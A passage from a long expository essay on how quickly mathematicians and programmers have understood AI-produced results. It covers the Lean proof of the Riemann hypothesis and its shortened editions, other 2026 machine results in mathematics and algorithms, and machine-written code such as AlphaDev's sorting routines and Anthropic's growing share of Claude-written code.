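Those pages also draw on many subjects, including automorphic forms, Galois representations and the geometry of lattices. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio commented that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that well, so understanding the whole proof may take a community rather than one person.

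Tony Zador, who points out that he isn't a mathematician, takes a different view. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* he compares Claude's approach to the brute force that Deep Blue used against Kasparov. This may be a fair description of how Claude searched, although Alpöge guided it for months. The comparison is less convincing for the result, because the proof has an idea behind it that fits on a page, whereas the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples has no known idea behind it beyond trying cases.

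Zador also writes that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas of mathematics. Using a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated roots looks like a new connection, and a connection between known subjects should be easier for people to learn than a new subject.

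### From 17 million lines to a written proof

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November, the day after the release, and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with the AI systems Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader can use the guide to understand the plan and follow the reduction, but not the whole proof. It also works in full through the simplest case, which involves a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate. This may help more than another general outline would, since mathematicians often learn a method from its simplest case.

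Naskręcki's atlas is more useful for navigating the proof. It divides the argument into fourteen components and links 107 definitions and theorems to their exact locations in the code. Computers have also checked the easy half separately, taking the bound as an explicit assumption. Readers can use the atlas to find a particular step, but they still have to read the Lean code to see why it is right.

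While these guides appeared, about two hundred volunteers were trying to tidy up the original code. By 25 November they had reduced it to 14.6 million lines. That day Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, a new version of the proof with a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of 76,000. The Lean community replaced its main copy with one based on the readable edition the same day. Rubinstein checked the compact edition with six kernels in five hours, and all of them accepted it.

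Takamatsu and colleagues found that the shorter version did not come from deleting unnecessary material. The five main theorems depended, directly or indirectly, on 95% of the definitions and theorems in the volunteers' version, so deleting the other 5% would have removed less than 3% of the lines in those definitions and theorems. Of the 26,018 definitions and theorems in the community's copy of the new version, only 47 matched one in the volunteers' version by name or statement, and nine of those were the fixed statements of what the proof had to show.

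The new version has fewer definitions and theorems by a factor of more than 33, but their average length is still about 13.6 lines. It also separates a general library from the material specific to this proof, while the main parts of the old version all depended on each other. This kind of change makes a large argument easier to divide into chunks. The rewrite also suggests that the first version was long mostly because of how Claude had written it, and much less because of the mathematics. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how Sernau, his colleagues and Claude divided the rewriting among them, so we can't tell how much understanding it required from people.

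The instructions that came with the shorter proof state that it "has passed machine checks only" and that "No mathematician has read it through". So when this version came out, people had not gone beyond checking it. It helped understanding mainly by giving other authors a much smaller argument to write about.

By 30 November, Rubinstein had written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a readable 73-page account, which Claude drafted under his direction. McBurnett writes that Adriazola identifies precisely which steps in his account are still accepted without proof. A mathematician could read either document in a few days and learn the plan of the proof, but neither is a complete proof.

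Liu's paper, from the end of November, goes much further. It is nearly 700 pages long and follows Sernau's arrangement of the argument. It gives every proof in ordinary mathematical language or cites the existing literature, without relying on the Lean code, so mathematicians can follow the entire argument without learning Lean.

It is harder to know whether anyone has done so yet. Liu thanks AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for help with drafting, reasoning, checking references and auditing, so his name on the paper doesn't establish that he has gone through every line himself. He also thanks a colleague, Kaiwen Jin, for pointing out an error, so at least one other person has read part of it carefully. There is no sign so far that anyone else has checked the whole text. An error in Liu's text wouldn't threaten the theorem, because the kernels have accepted the formal versions, but it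 could keep readers from following the proof.

Specialists have also started to explain the proof in person. The Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about it on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected on the day of the release that distilling the ideas would take years. Buzzard said in the first few days, before the proof was shortened, that nobody knew why the theorem was true. Work since then has gone faster than either comment might suggest, but most of it has shortened and organized the proof. A reader who wants to know why the errors $L$ and $I$ are small still has to work through hundreds of pages. Alpöge thinks any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment" and that mathematicians lack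 the right concepts.

### How long would it take to read?

Suppose a mathematician reads one line of Lean every ten seconds for eight hours a day, or 2,880 lines a day, and works 250 days a year. The table includes the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2.

| Formal proof | Lines | Reading time |
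|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, first release | 17.4 million | 24 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, volunteers' version | 14.6 million | 20 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 18 years |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable edition | 300,000 | 104 working days |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | 76,000 | 26 working days |

The first version would take more than half a career, and the compact edition about five weeks. Someone who started the compact edition the day after its release and took no holidays would finish at the end of December.

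These figures are rough. Ten seconds is more than enough for a line that repeats the one before it, but far too little for a line that uses an unfamiliar definition. The compact edition probably isn't four times quicker to read than the readable one, since each of its lines covers more of the proof. The calculation also includes only the time needed to follow the steps, and a reader who has followed them might still not grasp the idea.

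The number of lines in a formal proof can greatly overstate how long it takes to understand the argument. By this calculation, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 18 years to read, but experts have understood the argument since the 1990s. They learned it from about 130 pages of papers by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, and from the earlier work those papers cite. A formal proof has to include, in complete detail, every cited result that isn't already in Lean's library, while a specialist already knows many of these results and can read the rest as needed.

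The length of the formal Riemann proof is also a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. The first release had 17 million lines, but that was only a third more than the formal proof of a theorem that people understand well. The compact edition has 76,000 lines, less than 1% as many as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet no mathematician understands the Riemann proof as well as that one. Liu's 700 pages may be a better guide to the work involved. At an hour a page, they would take about 87 working days to read, and a reader who doesn't know the background would need much longer.

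### Extending the proof before grasping it

On 29 November, nine days after the release, Liu and the AI company Axiom each published an extension of the method. Every number system of a certain kind has its own zeta function, and the *extended* Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about the zeros of all these functions as the original makes about one. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the third rung on a ladder of generalizations, above the original hypothesis and the one for Dirichlet *L*-functions.

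For simple systems such as the Gaussian integers, the extended hypothesis already follows from Alpöge's result. The new papers deal with two large families that include much more complicated systems. The first family includes the system built from a root of $x^3-4x-1=0$, an equation whose three roots are all real, and the second consists of CM fields. Both papers use chains of theta lifts and determinants, but Axiom starts with the first family and then moves to CM fields, while Liu enlarges the number system to a CM field and then works back down. McBurnett notes that Axiom's version still assumes three published theorems.

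People normally extend an idea after they have grasped it, as with Euclid's proof about primes. This time the extensions came before anyone had grasped the whole argument, or at least before anyone could publicly explain it. The people who extended the proof must have understood it well enough to know which parts depended on the number system. But they may not have needed to know why every estimate works, since some carry over unchanged and AI systems can adapt many of the others. The two papers are good evidence that the method applies to problems beyond the one it was made for, but weaker evidence that any person could have extended it without a machine.

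## How quickly have people understood other machine results in mathematics and algorithms?

AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. People simplified some of the other results within days, but seem to have made little progress in understanding OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The table shows the highest level of understanding that people appear to have reached for each result.

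| Result | Released in 2026 | Kind | Length as released | First simpler account | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | May | Counterexample | – | Companion paper by nine mathematicians | Extending |
| Jacobian conjecture | 20 July | Counterexample | One tweet | Within weeks, by Terence Tao | Checking, some grasping |
| Zeros of the zeta function | August | Proof of a bound | – | With the release, by two Anthropic mathematicians | Grasping, by specialists |
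| Navier–Stokes equations | 8 September | Construction | 166 pages, 616,000 lines of Lean | None so far | Checking |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | 5 October | Algorithm | Simplified before release | Before release, by two computer scientists | Extending |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Algorithm | 67 pages | Within two days, by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali | Extending |
| Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Proof | – | – | Checking, by five experts |

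The Yang–Mills result is that the quantum theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted OpenAI's proof in November but said that it did not properly credit the human work it relies on.

### Two counterexamples and a bound

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was about maps whose coordinates are polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x+y^2,\,y)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, which sends $(u,v)$ to $(u-v^2,\,v)$. The conjecture was that such an inverse exists whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample is a map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place, and anyone with a computer algebra program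 can check one.

Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in a tweet on 20 July. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Anthropic's model Fable had found it on its own. People could check it at once, but checking it didn't show them how anyone would think of it. Tao worked through it in a long exchange with GPT-5.6 to make it seem less miraculous, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force. This is encouraging for people who want to know why the counterexample exists, because one that only brute force could find might have no reason behind it.

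The unit distance disproof needed both an example and a proof that the point sets contain so many unit distances. The mathematicians who cut the argument to about four pages were well prepared. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample. The model's construction uses number fields of increasing degree. Tsimerman recalled considering this approach but finding it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, according to vzocca, a Substack commenter who quotes him.

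In August, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was 41.6%. Anthropic says the proof combines results that number theorists had published since 2000. The proof uses a quadratic form, an expression like $3x^2+2y^2-z^2$, in which zeros on the line account for positive terms and zeros off the line account for negative ones. An inequality then shows that many terms must be positive.

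The simplest inequality of this kind is easy to explain. Suppose the coefficients of a form add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20. If $k$ of the coefficients are positive, those $k$ must add up to at least 10, since the negative ones only lower the total. But $k$ numbers whose squares add up to at most 20 have a sum of at most $\sqrt{20k}$. So $k$ is at least 5.

Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman wrote a short note for experts, which Anthropic published with the result. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Goldston was an author of some of the work the paper combines, so he had much less to learn than most readers.

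### How two computer scientists simplified a faster algorithm

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. The list −9, −4, 1, 3, 8 does, because −9 + 1 + 8 = 0. A textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of $n$ places, and the classic methods take about $n^3$ steps. Computer scientists had failed for decades to lower either exponent. They came to assume it was impossible and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too.

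Claude found a way to lower both exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) brings them down to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement would save only about 1% of the steps even without overhead, and the overhead is enormous. The result matters because it refutes the assumption.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a task about matrices, which are tables of numbers. Imagine that $N$ people each tick the hobbies they like on a list of $D$ hobbies, and the task is to count the hobbies that certain pairs of people have in common. If there are 10,000 hobbies and the task covers one pair in a hundred, comparing those pairs one by one takes 10,000 steps each, or about 100 steps per pair when averaged over all possible pairs. A fast method for multiplying matrices takes about one step per possible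 pair, but it finds the answers for all of them, and most are unwanted. The new algorithm takes only about 0.56 steps per possible pair, ignoring constant factors and provided that $N$ is astronomically large.

Fast matrix multiplication began in 1969, when Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be divided into four blocks, and each block into four smaller ones, so the saving applies again at each level. The calculation forms a tree whose leaves are single multiplications. Each entry of the answer combines the results from some of the leaves.

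Claude's idea was to visit only the leaves that the wanted entries need. This saves little if those entries together need nearly every leaf. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that the idea works with an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. With that identity, each entry has one leaf of its own and shares all its others with many entries, so the total number of leaves stays small. They had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Once they saw the algorithm, they probably had little left to learn except why this identity works where the others had failed.

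They then made the algorithm easier to read. They explained the earlier work from the beginning and avoided the language of tensors, which specialists normally use, so that readers without that background could follow it. They also left out some slightly faster but much more complicated algorithms generated with Claude.

The paper also gives stronger versions of the result. One can do its preparation before it is given the pairs to answer questions about, and another works for real numbers as well as whole numbers. The same technique speeds up many other problems, including packing a knapsack and comparing the branching structures of RNA molecules. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that they could not make similar progress on finding four numbers that add up to zero. By the standard of Euclid's proof about primes, they can extend the idea and know some of its limits.

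### The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT is about formulas such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that takes only

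$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent still grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$.

Both algorithms count the solutions. A clause has the value 1 if a choice satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of the clauses' values is 1 only if the choice satisfies every clause, so the sum of these products over all choices is the number of solutions.

Some sums of products are quick to calculate because they split into separate sums. If $x$ and $y$ each have a thousand possible values, adding up $f(x)g(y)$ term by term over all pairs takes a million multiplications. But the total equals the sum of the $f$ values times the sum of the $g$ values, which takes only one multiplication. The sum for 3-SAT doesn't split this way because the clauses share variables.

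Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's algorithm gets around this. It turns the sum into a network in which every node has a table of numbers, and every two nodes share some bits (zeros and ones) on which they must agree. A test of whether two bits agree can be written as

$$[x=y]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(-1)^x(-1)^y.$$

The right side is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ. In each of its two terms, the part that depends on $x$ is separate from the part that depends on $y$, so the link between the nodes disappears. On its own, this gains nothing, because every test doubles the number of terms, which is as bad as trying both values of every bit.

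The algorithm therefore rewrites the tests on many links together as a sum of positive and negative terms, each quick to calculate. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. In a version with four nodes, Majdoddin uses the eight-square identity, which extends the formula for products of sums of two squares to sums of eight squares.

The square root in the running time comes from the repetition. Each extra level of the method squares the number of nodes it can handle, but divides the exponent by only about $\sqrt2$. Starting from two nodes, four levels give 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 nodes, while the exponent falls to about a quarter. In general, handling $K$ nodes divides the exponent by about $\sqrt{\log_2 K}$.

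This gain grows so slowly that the algorithm is useless in practice. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin calculated that the bound Anthropic proved beats the best older methods only beyond about $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin and Claude lowered this threshold to about $2^{420}$, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### From a machine's paper to an elementary proof

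Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, but the page is still labelled "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI's paper is 67 pages long, according to Hermes's *ETH Is Dead* (2026).

OpenAI announced its result on Monday, 26 October. By Wednesday the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow praised them for aiming for simplicity rather than the best possible bound, and recommended O'Donnell's paper to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. A weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, as long as the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than every constant multiple of $n$.

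A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a different, 18-page proof, which they call elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions. People who can prove a result in a new way almost certainly understand at least one reason why it holds. The explanation had also begun to reach non-specialists. Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, outlined the argument on 21 November for a blog that also covers philosophy and origami.

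Computer scientists also quickly worked out what the result changes. Many had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of this work needs only slight changes. It replaces the hypothesis with an older one from 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm for 3-SAT has an exponent as small as $n^{0.99}$, or $n$ to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't refute the older hypothesis, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$, however small.

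*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the result to a general class of idealised computers that are allowed to guess. Fortnow pointed out that the algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Within about five weeks, people had simplified the result, proved it differently, extended it and found some of its limits, often with help from AI.

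### The verified proofs that were horrendous to read

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. On 8 September, OpenAI released a proof that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours.

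Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for a year on similar questions about simpler equations. They used several AI systems and built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. On 15 August they obtained a proof that a flow can break down under the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. A week later they had verified it in Lean.

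Buckmaster called the first machine proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". After the verification, the two worked around the clock to understand it and make it readable. They announced their results in September, a few hours before OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers. He described the one on the Euler equations as "AI slop".

Yet Tao recalled that Buckmaster had explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour phone call. So people understood at least the outline of the proof before anyone had written it up well. Thurston had described the same gap between hearing a proof explained and reading it. A badly written proof is therefore not good evidence that people can't understand its ideas.

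There is no comparable account of OpenAI's proof. When *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* appeared, soon after the release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages, and there is no sign that anyone has done so since. Length alone can't explain this, because reading the proof at an hour a page would take about 21 working days, and three months have passed.

A shortage of specialists may be one reason, since Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else working on this approach. Another may be that Lean has made reading less urgent. Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing up an explanation. Once they have the credit and know the proof is right, they have less reason to hurry with the explanation.

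### Why some results were quicker to understand

Gowers noted in August that most of the machines' successes had been counterexamples. These are often quick to check. A reader can check a polynomial map, for example, with routine algebra. The Navier–Stokes result is in a sense a counterexample too, because a single flow that breaks down shows that smooth flows don't always stay smooth, but checking that flow takes 166 pages of argument.

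The shortening of the Riemann proof has already shown that length is a poor guide to difficulty, and even a short proof can be hard to read. *Even more on AI and math* is a theorist's account of a problem he posed in 2015, which nobody solved until O'Donnell gave it to ChatGPT. The resulting proof was just over seven pages long and in the theorist's own research area, but he could not see the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in his head. He decided it would be easier to prove the result himself, and found a two-page proof of a slightly stronger result.

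He thought the model had "powered through" complications where most mathematicians would have stopped to look for something simpler. This fits Asvin G.'s suggestion that a machine needs concepts less because it can search further. But a simpler proof existed, and knowing the answer in advance helped him find it.

Part of the difficulty is the writing. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's proofs explains routine preparations at length but introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. A reader of such a proof can follow every line without noticing which one is crucial. A better writer, human or machine, could fix this without any new mathematics.

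How quickly people understand a result seems to depend more on how close it is to known methods than on its length. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried nearly the same approach, Tsimerman had considered the right kind of number field, and Goldston had helped write some of the papers that Claude combined. They all had most of the necessary concepts before they saw the result. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also followed a human programme, so being close to known methods is not enough if few people know those methods.

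At the other extreme, hundreds of published results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so many computer scientists had both the background and a strong reason to read the refutation. People could also simplify it by proving a weaker result, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did when they left out the faster algorithms. A proof that answers a yes-or-no question may be harder to simplify this way, because a weaker estimate might not answer the question.

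These explanations are hard to separate with only seven results, since the quickest cases were close to known methods and also had many qualified readers. In several of those cases, people simplified the work before the public saw it, so the time between release and simplification understates how long people took.

Experts also have limited time. When his students told him about the refutation, Aaronson (2026) joked that "the endless buffet continues" while people were still struggling to digest "the previous courses". If machines keep producing results at this rate, people may not get around to understanding some of them simply because they are busy with others.

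### Which results the public hears about

The companies decide which results to announce, and they don't report all their failures. On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged there were some. Anthropic was more open about its zeta function result, disclosing that Claude had first tried 650 ideas that didn't work.

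Unreported failures could make machine results look easier to understand than they will be in the future. Today's systems may mostly solve problems that yield to a new combination of known methods, which specialists can learn quickly. If the remaining problems need new concepts, people may take much longer to understand their solutions. So how quickly people understood the results of 2026 is weak evidence about results that only stronger systems will find.

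Publicity also affects who reads a proof. When a company announces a solution to a famous problem, experts take an interest, and the company sometimes recruits mathematicians to explain it. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A machine proof of a minor result may have no readers. The theorist with the seven-page proof put in the effort because he had cared about the problem for years, and he mentions a colleague who has a collection of AI-generated proofs but hasn't had time to write them up.

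There is also some bias in the other direction, because famous problems are often harder than ordinary ones and their proofs may be longer. An ordinary machine result may therefore be easier to understand than the proof about Navier–Stokes, even if fewer people try.

### Proofs by people that others could not read

People have also written proofs that other people could not understand. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that he said proved the abc conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that when $a+b=c$ for whole numbers with no common factor, $c$ is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ and $c$. For $5+27=32$, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than $c$.

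Mochizuki based his argument on his own theory, which had a large new vocabulary, and few number theorists got through it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most experts elsewhere remained unconvinced.

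Readers could put questions to the author, yet after nine years they still disagreed about whether the argument was correct. In that respect, this case was worse than any of the machine proofs. A formal proof would have settled whether the argument was correct, as it did for Navier–Stokes, even if nobody had understood the theory any better.

Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis made a circular argument. A trained reader could understand a given page, but without computers people might have needed months to be sure of the circularity. A reader who got stuck could not tell whether the mathematics was hard or the manuscript was wrong.

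Readers who can't see why a step in a formally verified proof holds still know that it does, provided the text matches the formal version. That makes it more reasonable to spend weeks on a verified machine proof that is very hard to read than on an equally difficult manuscript that nobody has checked.

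## Can programmers understand the code that machines write?

Programmers may fail to understand machine-written code because it uses a strange method, because there is too much of it, or because they didn't build the program themselves. Only the first of these reasons has much to do with superhuman ability. Large companies had more code than any employee could read long before AI wrote any of it, and programmers have always had to work on programs that other people wrote.

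### A sorting routine with one instruction fewer

In 2023 Google DeepMind's system AlphaDev found a shorter way to sort three numbers. Such small routines matter because programs that sort long lists often divide them into short ones, and so use the routines many times. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev, an extension of AlphaZero, treated programming as a game. On each turn it added one instruction, such as copying a number or comparing two. It earned a reward for programs that sorted test inputs correctly and quickly. Its routine for three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version.

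The human version starts with the numbers in slots A, B and C and makes three comparisons:

1. Compare B and C, and swap them if necessary, so that B ≤ C.
2. Compare A and C. Copy the smaller number into a new slot, P, and the larger into C, which now holds the largest of the three.
3. Compare P and B. Put the smaller number in A and the larger in P.

Slots A, P and C then hold the numbers in increasing order. In words, the instructions for step 3 were:

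```
copy P into A
compare P with B
if P >= B, copy B into A
if P < B,  copy B into P
```

A listing of the whole routine by the programmer Justine (2023) shows that AlphaDev left out the first of these. The result is still correct. A still holds its original number after step 2, and there are two cases to check.

- If P ≥ B, the third line replaces whatever is in A with B, so the missing copy makes no difference.
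- If P < B, A keeps its original number, so that number has to be P. Step 2 chose P as the smaller of A and C, and C was at least as large as B. Since P is less than B, it can't have come from C. It must have come from A, so A already holds the right number.

For example, if A, B and C start as 1, 3 and 2, step 1 gives B = 2 and C = 3. Step 2 then copies 1 into P, and A already contains 1.

This argument takes a few minutes to follow, and Mankowitz and colleagues point out that people can make the same saving wherever this pattern of comparisons occurs in a larger sorting routine. Another of AlphaDev's programs sorts lists of up to four numbers. The human version has a separate routine for each length, while AlphaDev's sorts the first three numbers and then inserts the fourth where it belongs. AlphaDev's version has 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the human one. Readers could understand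 both of AlphaDev's programs without a "codic cortex", the special sense for code that Yudkowsky imagined.

AlphaDev's lead over people may also have been smaller than the comparison suggests. In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), a programmer presents a simple routine for sorting three numbers that seems to run faster than AlphaDev's. He doesn't claim to have invented it, because he thinks someone had very likely written it before.

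It is harder to explain why one correct routine is faster than another, because speed depends on the inner workings of the processor. For programs that choose between several paths, Mankowitz and colleagues found that fewer instructions didn't always save time, so they timed the programs on 100 machines. A programmer can prove from the code that such a program sorts correctly, but may have to run it to find out how fast it is.

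### A machine-made rule in ordinary code

AlphaDev wrote processor instructions, which few programmers read. According to Slashdot's *AI system devises first optimizations to sorting code in over a decade*, the team had to work backwards to C++ code that would produce the same instructions before adding the routines to a standard library.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) avoids this problem by writing ordinary source code. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Some of the resulting programs are in daily use. Later systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work similarly.

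One of them helps decide which computer in Google's data centres should run a job. Let $c$ be the fraction of a computer's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ the fraction of its free memory. The program prefers the computer with the lowest value of

$$c+m+\frac{c}{m}+\frac{m}{c}.$$

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A computer with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free has $c=m=0.25$ and a total of 2.5. One with 20 cores and 10 gigabytes free has $c=0.1$, $m=0.8$ and a total of about 9. The program picks the first. On the second computer, the job would leave 18 cores free but only 2 gigabytes of memory for other jobs.

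The last two terms are smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule avoids using up one resource while some of the other is left unused. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also said that engineers could understand, predict and debug such a rule more easily than a neural network. A programmer can explain what each term is for, but probably can't explain why the four should count equally, except that the formula did well in tests.

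Readable code helps less when it only produces a table of numbers. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. People can read that program and still not know why the table of coefficients it found works.

### A circuit that didn't follow its wiring diagram

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of Sussex University built a circuit that was much harder to understand than any of these programs. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used artificial evolution to design it on a real chip that he could rewire. He tested many random arrangements, kept the better ones, varied them and tested again. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) reports that after thousands of generations the circuit could distinguish a 1 kHz signal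 from a 10 kHz one. It had no clock, although comparing frequencies normally requires some way of measuring time.

The circuit occupied a ten-by-ten array of cells. Thompson could hold many of them at a constant value without affecting the result. But the circuit performed worse when he held certain other cells constant, even though the wiring diagram showed no connection between them and the working part. They must have influenced it by some other route. Thompson suspected electromagnetic effects or the shared power supply, but he couldn't fully explain what these cells did.

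Engineers normally design digital circuits so that such effects don't matter, which lets them think about one part at a time. Thompson's evolved circuit didn't have to follow this convention, because he rewarded only its output. Programmers are unlikely to face quite the same difficulty, because the text of a program normally determines its output, even when a machine wrote the program. But a machine rewarded only for correct and fast programs is also not rewarded for keeping the parts of a program separate.

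### More code than people can read

The amount of machine-written code is a more immediate problem for programmers at the leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which summarises a securities filing, reports that Claude's share passed 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

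Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But quantity matters to someone who has to read the code. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024, and a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour. Reading a day's code would have taken 20 minutes, and reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours.

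Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review Claude's work. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People are also handing over some of the planning. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This could make code harder to understand later, because asking the person who made a decision is often a better way to understand it than reading the code.

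Anthropic expected human review to become a bottleneck if people couldn't keep up with Claude, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that it already has. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, reads each proposed change first. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

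A large amount of code can consist of parts that are each easy to understand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. This suggests that a person could have written each fix, and so could probably understand it, but reading all of them would still take a long time. How easy code is to understand also depends on its style. Anthropic counts being easy to understand as part of code quality, and many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

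### Learning a library with an assistant

Controlled experiments can measure how much understanding a programmer loses by not writing the code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Trio helps programs do several things at once, and one task was to write a timer that ticked while other functions ran. Half of the developers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

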